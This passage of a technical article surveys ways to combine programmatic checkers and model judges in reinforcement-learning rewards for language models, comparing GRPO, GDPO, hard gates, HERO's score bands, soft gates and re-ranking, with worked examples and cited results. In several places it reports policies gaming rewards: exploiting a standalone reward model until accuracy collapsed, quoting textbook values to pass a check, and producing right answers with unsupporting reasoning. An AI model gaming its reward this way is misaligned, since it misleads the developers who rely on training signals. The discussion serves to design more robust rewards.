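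Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of component i after weighting, σ is that of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the other components. If the components are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to σᵢ / σ, so the component that varies most has the most influence.

In the half-life group, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the checker's scores and 0.31 for the judge's. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.15 and 0.22, so the effective split is about 41 to 59 rather than 30 to 70. This split changes from group to group. On a prompt where the judge scores every rollout between 0.79 and 0.82 and the checker accepts half of them, the checker accounts for almost all the difference in total scores despite its smaller weight.

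Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward came from BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other from a readability score that varied more. With ordinary GRPO on the summed reward, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model wrote plain English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the team normalized each reward separately before adding them, it preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

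### Normalizing each reward separately

The best-known version of this remedy is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), from Nvidia. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) motivate it in *GDPO* with a group of two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so a rollout's total can be 0, 1 or 2. If the two totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better rollout now satisfies two requirements that the other one fails. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size; the formula used for the half-life tables would give −1 and +1 in both cases.

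GDPO normalizes first and adds afterwards:

1. For each reward k, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation: zₖⱼ = (rₖⱼ − μₖ) / σₖ, where j is the rollout.
2. Add the normalized scores with their weights: Sⱼ = Σₖ wₖzₖⱼ.
3. Normalize the sums over the whole training batch: Aⱼ = (Sⱼ − μ_batch) / (σ_batch + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

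The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and some runs without it failed to converge. Without the batch step, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41.

GDPO also gives more credit for a success that is rare in the group. Suppose that two of four rollouts satisfy only the first requirement, one satisfies only the second, and one satisfies neither. GRPO gives the first three equal credit because each has a total of 1. With the formula from the half-life tables, GDPO gives +0.42 to each rollout that satisfies the first requirement and +0.73 to the one that satisfies the second.

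GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, but it still can't distinguish every combination of scores. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each totals 1, and write that GDPO would yield non-zero advantages. Each reward does so on its own, but the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites. With equal weights they cancel, and the final advantages are zero, as with GRPO.

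*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous scores. If a trainer adds the rewards first, combinations with the same total become indistinguishable. In the half-life group, this happens to A and C at a checker weight of exactly 1/3, where both total 0.6. GDPO distinguishes them at that weight but favors C, the wrong answer.

Separate normalization removes the extra influence the checker had from its wider spread. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the sums before the batch step are −0.15 for A, +0.98 for B, +0.38 for C and −1.21 for D. A was slightly above the mean under the plain weighted sum, but the update now pushes it down. The checker weight at which A overtakes C rises from 0.33 to 0.45, so a developer who switches to GDPO needs to choose the weights again.

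### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved on GRPO by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. When the team ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format.

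The mathematics experiments combined a reward for the correct answer with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four, and tied in one. It produced fewer overlong responses in all 15. The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a competition for secondary-school students, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so on this benchmark GDPO mostly avoided the damage that the length reward did under GRPO. It also cut the share of overlong responses from 91.5% to 6.5%.

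With two rewards, GDPO raised pass rates on programming problems by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its responses were too long.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) separately compares GDPO and GRPO on programming, with seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, the two were within 0.2 points of each other for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion. The paper's own method beat both at every size. It keeps the summed reward but changes the number that divides it, because one reward on a large scale can dominate that number. In the paper's example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance. Changing the divisor changes how strongly one prompt's group counts relative to another's. It doesn't alter the ranking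 or the balance of components within a group, so it wouldn't help A overtake C.

None of the rewards in these GDPO and CorrGRPO experiments came from a judge that scores quality.

### Lowering a weight and adding a condition

In the mathematics runs, the models first learned to stay within the length limit, which is much easier than solving a competition problem. This happened with every method the team used. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward was close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped.

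A natural response is to lower the weight of the easy reward. Liu and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 0.4 points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. It clearly rose only at 0.25.

The cancellation described earlier probably explains part of the GRPO result. When every answer in a group is wrong, only length varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on length. With GDPO, that division doesn't cancel the weight, yet lowering it still had little effect, so the difference in difficulty must matter too.

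The team then made the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. The table shows the results on AIME, with both weights at 1.

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Overlong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
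| Only if correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition, GDPO was more accurate than the original model and still removed most of the overlong responses. GRPO gained on AIME but lost between 0.9 and 1.1 points on three of the other four benchmarks. With the condition in place, lowering the length weight led to steadily more long responses, as one would expect.

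Giving a component of a hybrid reward a small weight may not stop a policy from optimizing it if it is easy to learn. In the half-life task, a confident paragraph about background radiation may well be easier to learn than a correct fit. If the judge rewards that paragraph whether or not the fit is correct, lowering the judge's weight from 0.7 to 0.5 might not change much.

### Separate normalization and a noisy judge

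The main objection to GDPO is that equal treatment helps a component only if its variation reflects real differences in quality. Suppose the judge scores in the earlier group (0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90) differ only because of noise, and the checker accepts only the second rollout. The table compares the advantages with equal weights and without GDPO's batch step.

| Rollout | Checker | Judge | Sum first (GRPO) | Normalize first (GDPO) |
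|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.91 | −0.56 | +1.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | +1.73 | +1.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.59 | −1.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.59 | −1.15 |

When the raw scores are added, the variation in the checker's scores outweighs the noise in the judge's. GDPO normalizes each score separately before adding them, so a meaningless difference of 0.01 in the judge's scores can count as much as the checker's distinction between the only correct answer and the wrong ones.

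*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the noise in the update when a trainer divides by the standard deviation. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so if the standard deviation shrinks to a tenth, the bound rises a hundredfold, other things being equal. This happens under GRPO when the total reward barely varies, and under GDPO when even one component barely varies.

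Experiments suggest that the danger arises in some setups but not all. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received an extra reward for their own predictions. Training collapsed with methods that divide by the spread within a group, but not with methods that skip this division. Separate normalization did worse than subtracting the mean alone. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains recommendation models with a reward equal to the share of people who named an item. An item named by one person out of 40 can then earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally once the developers controlled output length. The paper calls the amplification a worst case.

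GDPO has also worked with scores from models. Ye and colleagues trained image captioners on three judge-based rewards, for accuracy, coverage and language, and report better results with GDPO than with GRPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a preference score for generated images with a 0-or-1 checklist of whether the image matches the prompt. It reports that a plain sum was very hard to tune because the component with the larger variance dominated. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both.

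Whether to normalize the scores separately therefore depends on how large the judge's noise is relative to the true gaps between responses. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that the harm to GRPO occurs in groups where that ratio is high. A developer can estimate the ratio by having the judge score the same response several times and comparing the spread of those scores with the spread across the group.

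If the noise is too large, one option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which doesn't become tiny just because one group's scores are nearly equal. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalizes each of its three rewards this way. Another option is to skip the division, as *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* recommends, but the failed format training in Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that this can also fail.

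### Weights and formulas in use

Developers choose very different weights. The seven rewards in Hu and colleagues' programming experiment are 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for resembling a reference solution, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.20 for speed, and 0.05 for each of three smaller checks. With these weights, a program that passes the tests always scores higher than one that fails, because it gets at least 0.95 and a failing program gets at most 0.70.

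In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a model to predict how a computer environment, such as a terminal or a website, will respond to an agent's action. A judge grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the team multiplies the average by five to get a score between 5 and 25. For a subset of the data, a program also returns 0 or 1, which the team rescales to 0 or 25. The reward combines the judge and checker scores at a ratio of 9 to 1.

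With weights of 0.9 on the judge's scores and 0.1 on the check, passing the check is worth 2.5 points, and scoring one grade higher on three of the judge's five dimensions is worth 2.7. A prediction can therefore make up for failing the check fairly easily. The team nevertheless describes the check as an objective anchor against reward hacking, and the spread of the scores makes that more reasonable than it looks from the weights. If half of a group passes, the check contributes a standard deviation of 1.25 points, while judge scores with a standard deviation of 1 point contribute only 0.9. The combined reward converged stably, unlike two alternatives in which a judge made a single comparison, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

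Some commercial services let customers write the formula themselves. OpenAI's *Graders* documentation describes a "multigrader" for reinforcement fine-tuning, its service for training a model on a customer's own reward. The customer defines several graders, which can be text comparisons, Python functions or model judges but not other multigraders, and enters a formula that combines their scores. The formula can use basic arithmetic, powers and functions such as minimum, maximum, floor and logarithm, so a weighted sum takes one line. Multiplying the checker's score by the judge's gives a simple gate.

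OpenAI's example averages an exact check of an email address with an approximate check of a name. Responses with the wrong address score between 0 and 0.5, and those with the right one score between 0.5 and 1. The exact check's weight is at the one-half threshold derived above, so a response with the right address can tie with one that has the wrong address but can't score below it.

OpenAI is closing this fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The page also lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* describes o4-mini as the only model available for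 reinforcement training, so the service may have become unusable before its official end.

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced an expansion of its version that lets customers train o4-mini from more than 13 regions and use three GPT-4.1 models as judges. Its *reinforcement fine tuning* documentation from May also lists GPT-5, in private preview. Microsoft allows only one grader per job, but that grader can be a multigrader.

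## When should the checker's verdict take priority over the judge's?

With a weighted sum, a high enough judge score can make up for a failed check, as it did for rollout C. Some developers rule this out by design. The judge can still adjust an output's reward, but it can't lift an output that failed the check above one that passed. There are three common ways to do this:

- A hard gate multiplies the judge's score by the checker's verdict, so a failed output gets 0 whatever the judge thinks of it.
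- A lexicographic order ranks outputs by the checker's verdict and uses the judge only to break ties. In the table below, each rollout's reward is the number of rollouts ranked beneath it.
- Score bands reserve one interval for failed outputs and a higher one for passed outputs, and the judge decides where in its interval an output falls. The table uses −0.05 to 0.05 for failed outputs and 0.95 to 1.05 for passed ones. The best output of each kind goes to the top of its band and the worst to the bottom.

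The table gives the reward of each half-life rollout, with its GRPO advantage in parentheses.

| Rollout | Checker | Judge | Hard gate | Lexicographic order | Score bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 (+0.20) | 2 (+0.45) | 0.95 (+0.90) |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 (+1.55) | 3 (+1.34) | 1.05 (+1.09) |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 (−0.88) | 1 (−0.45) | 0.05 (−0.90) |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0 (−0.88) | 0 (−1.34) | −0.05 (−1.09) |

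All three designs put A above C, but the gate gives C and D the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from C's better method. The gate also makes A's reward equal to its judge score. If the judge had given A only 0.2, A would have fallen below the group's mean of 0.275, and training would have made a correct answer less likely. Rewarding the pass itself avoids this. If passed outputs get (1 + judge) / 2 and the rest get 0, A's actual judge score of 0.4 gives it a reward of 0.70 and an advantage of +0.68.

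A lexicographic order doesn't determine how far apart the rewards should be. With equal steps, B's lead over A is as large as A's lead over C, although the checker gave A and B the same verdict and C a different one. Giving each verdict its own band of rewards makes the spacing an explicit choice. Narrow bands keep the training signal close to that of the checker alone, which gave advantages of +1 and −1.

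### Precision matters more than recall

Ranking every accepted output above every rejected one makes sense if an accepted output that the judge scores low is still more likely to be good than a rejected output that the judge scores high. Whether this is true depends mainly on the checker's precision. The best checker in the tests by Tao and colleagues missed almost a third of the correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, so about 25% of the answers it rejected were correct. If the reward model has the same error rates on these rejected answers as on the whole set, about 54% of those it scores above its strictest threshold are correct, while every accepted answer is correct. The checker should therefore take priority here, even though its recall is poor.

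That calculation works because the checker and the judge both estimate whether the final answer is right. In the half-life task, they measure different things. The checker can be right every time about the number and still accept an analysis that quotes a textbook value, so its precision as a test of sound work is lower. Running the script on simulated counts with another half-life would raise that precision and strengthen the case for using the checker as a gate. The developer would still have to decide whether a right number from a careless analysis is worth more than a wrong number from a careful one, since error rates can't settle that question.

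### Hard gates in use

*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate with a threshold to train models that reason about images and video. Below the threshold, the reward is the accuracy score alone. At or above it, the reward is a weighted mean of accuracy, how well the response locates the objects it mentions, and how well its reasoning supports its answer. Several of these scores come from other models, and the gate is meant to keep their noise from pulling the policy away from correct answers.

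This form can give a less accurate response a higher reward if the accuracy score can fall between 0 and 1. With three equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, a response with an accuracy of 0.49 earns 0.49, but one with an accuracy of 0.50 and zeros on the other two scores earns only 0.17. Their accuracy score is always 0 or 1, so they don't have this problem.

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, gate one programmatic check with another. Code compares the intermediate results in a response with those in a reference solution, and the matches count only if the final answer is correct:

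R = 0.10·format + 0.25·correct + 0.75·correct·matches·(1 + 0.15·consistent)

The step matches have three times the weight of the answer, but a wrong answer earns at most 0.10 and a correct one at least 0.25. The weights therefore determine only how much the steps matter among correct answers. A well-formatted correct answer earns 0.35 if no steps match and 1.21 if they all match and the last one agrees with the answer, so a valid solution that takes a different route is at a disadvantage. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 points over the starting models, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, and the experiment didn't include a judge.

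The clearest evidence that only correct answers should earn a bonus comes from *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026). Wrong answers earn nothing, while a correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus that grows with how similarly training on the response and training on an expert's written solution would change the model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 9.2% of problems from a 2026 mathematics competition on the first attempt, compared with 8.0% when trained with ordinary GRPO, averaged over ten runs. When the team dropped the reward for correctness and kept only the bonus, accuracy fell well below ordinary GRPO's.

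Zheng and colleagues also prove that, apart from small format penalties, the bonus never lowers a correct response's reward and never lets a wrong response score higher than a correct one. But training can still discourage correct responses, because GRPO uses rewards only relative to the group's mean. If all eight rollouts are correct and half get a bonus, the other half fall below the mean and become less likely. Those may well be the unusual solutions, since on six problems the team examined, correct rollouts had an average similarity of 0.45 when they used the expert's method and 0.13 when they used another. Still, the policy didn't become noticeably narrower, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose.

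### How HERO works

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), the method that Tao and colleagues propose, is the best-known design with score bands. Its judge is AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model from their comparison of graders. For each prompt, HERO does the following:

1. The policy produces a group of rollouts, 8 or 16 depending on the model. The checker marks each one 0 or 1, and the reward model gives each one a score s.
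2. HERO splits the group into passed and failed rollouts. Within each part it rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1: m = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min + ε), where ε is again a tiny constant.
3. A failed rollout gets −α + 2αm, which lies between −α and α. A passed rollout gets (1 − β) + 2βm, which lies between 1 − β and 1 + β.
4. HERO multiplies every reward in the group by a weight that depends on the prompt.

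The bands don't overlap if the top of the lower one, α, is below the bottom of the upper one, 1 − β, which means α + β < 1. The paper allows each parameter to be as large as 1, so the formula doesn't guarantee this separation. With α = β = 0.6, a failed rollout could earn 0.6 and a passed one 0.4. In the main runs both parameters were 0.05 or 0.1, so their sum was well below 1.

The rescaling in step 2 discards the size of the differences between the judge's scores. If only two rollouts pass, they end up at opposite ends of their band whether their scores are 0.91 and 0.90 or 0.9 and 0.4. A rollout alone in its part of the group always gets the bottom of the band, so a lone correct answer gets 0.95 even if the reward model rates it very highly.

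The weight in step 4 is meant to favor difficult prompts. HERO measures difficulty by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores, σᵤ, and compares it with a running average σ̄:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σᵤ − σ̄)))

The main text gives limits of 0.5 and 2.0 with k = 5, while the appendix gives 0.4 and 3.0 with k = 6. A prompt with an average spread would get a weight of 1.25 with the main text's settings and 1.70 with the appendix's. A wide spread isn't quite the same as difficulty, because it can also reflect uncertainty in the reward model.

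### Results with Qwen3-4B-Base

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time, after a short round of supervised training. The table shows average accuracy first on four benchmarks whose answers are easy to check, then on two whose answers are hard to check. GPT-4o graded the answers on those two. Before reinforcement learning, the averages were 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
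|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO has the highest average in every row. When trained on easily verified problems, it beat training with the checker alone by 3.7 points on the easy benchmarks and 9.2 on the hard ones. Adding the reward model also raised the rate at which answers passed the checker during training, compared with using the checker alone.

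The paper's discussion gets one of these numbers wrong. It gives 47.4 as the checker's average on hard benchmarks and calls it slightly below the starting model's 47.1, although it is higher. In the table, 47.4 is the average on easy benchmarks, down slightly from 48.2, and the hard average rose from 47.1 to 54.2. The reward model's scores on the four easy benchmarks are also identical in the last two rows, which looks like a copying error.

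The "hard to verify" training problems were ones where a model's sampled answer had failed the check. Some were probably just hard to solve, so the second row isn't a clean test of what happens when a checker rejects correct answers.

The paper attributes the small gain in that row to the checker rarely accepting anything. The pattern reversed with a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B. HERO beat the checker on hard benchmarks by 2.3 points after training on easily verified problems and by 6.8 after training on hard ones. HERO had the best averages with this model too.

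A better checker might deliver part of the gain. The team also trained with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an answer matcher that gave only yes-or-no verdicts. On the mixed problems, the resulting averages were 58.0 and 63.3, both within a point of HERO's. On easily verified problems, they were 3.9 and 3.8 points below HERO's.

### What the ablations isolate

The ablations use the easily verified training problems and include only one benchmark for hard tasks, HardVerify-Math, on which HERO scored 73.2. The table shows the results when the reward model could separate rollouts in only one band, or in neither.

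| Rollouts that the reward model separates | Easy benchmarks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Passed only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Failed only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Separating failed rollouts helped about twice as much as separating passed ones. This fits the idea that a judge is most useful where the checker gives no signal, though it is unclear from the numbers alone whether the benefit came from groups in which every rollout failed or from groups with mixed results.

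The width of the bands, set by α and β, also mattered. On easily verified problems, raising both from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the scores to 59.4 and 68.6. On the mixed problems, 0.1 worked better than either 0.05 or 0.2.

Replacing the reward model with a 72-billion-parameter version, ten times as large, changed the scores to 62.8 and 71.4. Tao and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the design of the reward and not from the size of the judge. The differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, because HardVerify-Math has 250 problems and, with one attempt at each, the standard error of a score near 73 is about 2.8 points. HERO also did less well on this benchmark with OctoThinker-8B, which scored 28.4 after training with HERO on easily verified problems, compared with 31.6 after training with the checker alone.

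The team also tried plain weighted sums. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker, HardVerify-Math scores were between 60.2 and 61.4, far below HERO's. The low score at 0.9 is odd because, if the reward model's scores ran from 0 to 1, failed rollouts would get between 0 and 0.1 and passed ones between 0.9 and 1, almost the same as HERO's bands. But the raw scores averaged above 30 in some runs, and the paper doesn't describe rescaling them for the sum. Without rescaling, a ten-point difference in the reward model's score would outweigh the checker even if the reward model's weight were only 0.1. The comparison may therefore reflect mismatched scales more than the benefit of bands.

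### When every rollout fails

Narrow bands limit the judge's influence only when a group contains both passed and failed rollouts. Suppose all four half-life rollouts fail, and the judge rates two of them 0.9 and two 0.2. With α = 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so GRPO turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. The checker alone produced the same advantages when two rollouts passed and two failed.

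The judge's scores now determine the whole update, and making α smaller doesn't help because the division cancels it. The same happens with β when every rollout passes. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.1, compared with ±0.5 for the checker's verdict in a group where half the rollouts pass. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead would give ±0.2 if that deviation is about 0.5. Either change would keep the judge's influence small, which seems to be the purpose of the narrow bands.

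The reward model was not safe to use on its own. When Tao and colleagues trained with it alone on hard-to-verify problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero. The much better scores for the reward model in the results table must come from earlier in training or from another run.

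It is unclear whether HERO itself divides by the group's standard deviation. The appendix says that the team used GRPO in the verl library but gives no formula for the advantage. Dividing would also cancel the prompt weight if the weight were applied first, because the whole group shares it. Yet the paper reports that adding the weight raised scores from 60.8 to 62.0 on easy benchmarks and from 69.4 to 73.2 on HardVerify-Math. Perhaps the trainer skipped the division, in which case the weight works and the judge has little influence when every rollout fails. Perhaps it applied the weight after normalizing, as the paper's phrase "advantage reweighting" suggests. Or perhaps the weight had no effect and the gains were due to chance, which is plausible because the gain on HardVerify-Math is about ten problems out of 250.

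### What priority for the checker costs

A gate carries the checker's false negatives into the reward. If rollout C had the right half-life in a form that the checker couldn't read, a hard gate would give it the same reward as D. HERO's bands help only partly. C's advantage is −0.90 with bands of ±0.05 and −0.56 with bands of ±0.2, compared with −1.00 for the checker alone. Even if the judge scores C above D, C's advantage is still negative, so training makes C less likely.

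How much a wrongful rejection matters depends on why the checker rejected the answer. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the policy stopped using a format that the checker rejected and lost little. A policy can't adapt as easily if the checker rejects a valid method or answers that can't be written another way. Rechecking rejected answers with a matcher addresses the cause, and it seems a better first step than giving the judge more weight.

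A hard gate also gives no signal when a whole group fails, because every reward is then 0. Bands restore a signal there, but the judge alone determines the update, so they help only if the judge can rank failures. Tao and colleagues found that their reward model usually scored passed rollouts above failed ones in the same group, with a median AUROC of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). HERO doesn't use that ability, because the checker already separates passes from failures. It relies on the judge's ranking within each band, which this AUROC doesn't measure.

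The third drawback is a stronger incentive to pass the check by any means. By replacing its calculated half-life with the textbook value, C would gain 0.30 under the earlier weighted sum but 0.90 under the hard gate, because the judge's score then counts only if the check passes. A developer who uses a gate therefore has to put more effort into the check. But the gate also removes the incentive to write a persuasive account of a failed analysis. Liu and colleagues applied the same protection to an easy programmatic reward, and got better accuracy when they rewarded short answers only if the answers were correct.

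### Soft gates

A soft gate reduces the reward of an output that fails a requirement but doesn't set it to zero. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, use one to train a model that answers search queries on RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Rules and model judges score each answer on "bottom-line" requirements, such as factual grounding and format, and on quality, such as conciseness. The reward is the product of two averages:

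R = exp[(1/m) Σᵢ log((sᵢ + δ) / (1 + δ))] · (Σⱼ wⱼqⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ)

The first factor is a smoothed geometric mean of the m bottom-line scores sᵢ, and the second is a weighted mean of the quality scores qⱼ. The constant δ, set to 0.01, keeps the logarithm finite when a score is 0.

This gate becomes less strict as it covers more requirements. With one requirement, a score of 0 leaves about 1% of the quality score. With three requirements, one score of 0 leaves 21%, and with six it leaves 46%. Adding requirements to make the reward safer therefore weakens each of them, unless the formula also changes. If one failure should ruin an answer, the minimum of the scores or a plain product would be better.

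In the half-life task, with the checker as the only requirement, C would get about 0.009 and D about 0.002, both negligible compared with what A and B get. But if every rollout fails, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges these tiny differences to full size, as it does with bands.

Wu and colleagues compared the soft gate with a weighted sum of the same scores. The gated model did better on six of seven groups of criteria and slightly worse on basic answer quality. The largest gain, from 0.586 to 0.709, was on the use of retrieved evidence, which is a quality criterion and not a bottom-line one. They argue that the weighted sum gave up bottom-line performance for quality, but the model trained with it scored higher than the starting model on all three bottom-line groups. These scores come from the same reward system that trained both models. In a live test on RedNote, the share of users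 who searched again fell by 2.81%, but the comparison was with the production model, so it doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

### Re-ranking only the outputs that passed

Another option is to have the judge rank only the responses that pass the check. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) train a vision-language model to answer questions about images. The checker gives each correct answer 1 point. A judge then reads all the correct responses to the same question together and ranks them, with ties allowed. Each response's rank score is the share of the other correct responses that it beats, with a tie counting as half. Subtracting the average rank score leaves a bonus between −0.5 and +0.5, which is added to the checker's point, so a correct answer always earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one earns 0.

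For the half-life group, B gets 1.5, A gets 0.5, and C and D get 0. The mean is 0.5, so A's advantage is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages it. If more than half of a group passes and there are no ties, the correct response whose reasoning the judge ranks lowest scores below the mean, so training makes it less likely.

The team measured accuracy on five benchmarks. They also measured the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their stated reasoning, using a separate judging procedure to assess consistency.

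| Reward | Correct | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Checker alone | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Checker plus a reward model for steps | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Checker plus a judge, one response at a time | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Checker plus ranking of correct responses | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Training on the checker alone produced more right answers, but nearly all the extra ones came with reasoning that didn't support them. In one example, the reasoning arrives at −11 but the final answer is 10. These responses closely resemble rollout A, and both ways of using a judge largely prevented them.

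Ranking's 2.4-point lead over scoring one response at a time could come from the comparison itself or from the gate, which gives wrong answers no ranking bonus. The judge that scored responses singly had no such gate and could give a wrong answer up to 1 point, enough to tie with a correct one. Jia and colleagues also report that repeated ranking gave more stable rewards, with an average variance of 0.016 instead of 0.026. If that average includes wrong answers, part of the drop is automatic, because their ranking bonus is always 0.

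HERO's ablation seems to show the opposite, since the judge helped more with failed rollouts than with passed ones, but the two experiments measured different things. HERO's benchmarks count right answers, and ranking failures can help a policy find more of them. Ranking successes mostly changes which right answers the policy prefers, and a benchmark that doesn't score the reasoning will leave much of that benefit unmeasured.

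### Choosing a design

A hard gate suits a requirement that the output is worthless without, provided the check is accurate and the policy passes it fairly often. Re-ranking suits a policy that already passes often but for poor reasons. It needs at least two passing rollouts in a group, so it does nothing for problems at the edge of the policy's ability. Bands make more sense for those problems, if someone has tested the judge's ranking of failures and the trainer doesn't scale the reward differences between failures up to full size. Soft gates are useful when several requirements have graded scores and none should decide the outcome alone. If the checker often accepts bad work, a weighted sum is a better choice than any of these designs because it at least limits the damage from the checker's errors.

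One task can use more than one of these methods. If a half-life script doesn't run, there is nothing to assess, so a hard gate is reasonable. The numerical check could set the bands early in training, when few rollouts pass, and the developer could switch to re-ranking once most do. None of these experiments tested such a switch. Even a completely reliable check may not deserve priority. For example, a program can detect with near certainty that an answer quotes too many digits, but this is a small fault and the answer should lose only one point for it.

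## How can checks on intermediate steps give partial credit?

A long derivation can go wrong at many steps, but a check on its final answer returns only right or wrong. If a policy gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.8, it solves a five-step problem 33% of the time and a twenty-step problem only 1.2% of the time. About 91% of groups of eight rollouts on the longer problem then contain no correct answer, so they provide no training signal for GRPO.

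In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every rollout on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a standard dataset, and on 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of ordinary GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

A final check also assigns credit imprecisely when some rollouts succeed, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade each step in 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems. It graded 49.9% of the steps as correct in solutions with a wrong answer, and 18.2% of the steps as wrong in solutions with a right answer.

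### One sign error in five steps

Suppose a 2 kg block starts sliding up a slope at 6 m/s, so its kinetic energy is 36 J. Gravity pulls it down the slope with a force of 10 N, and friction is 2 N. The problem asks for the block's kinetic energy when it slides back to its starting point. Response X makes a sign error in the first step.

| Step | Correct solution | Response X |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Net force on the way up | 10 + 2 = 12 N | 10 − 2 = 8 N |
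| 2. Deceleration | 12 / 2 = 6 m/s² | 8 / 2 = 4 m/s² |
| 3. Distance up the slope | 6² / (2 × 6) = 3 m | 6² / (2 × 4) = 4.5 m |
| 4. Energy lost to friction, both ways | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 J | 2 × 2 × 4.5 = 18 J |
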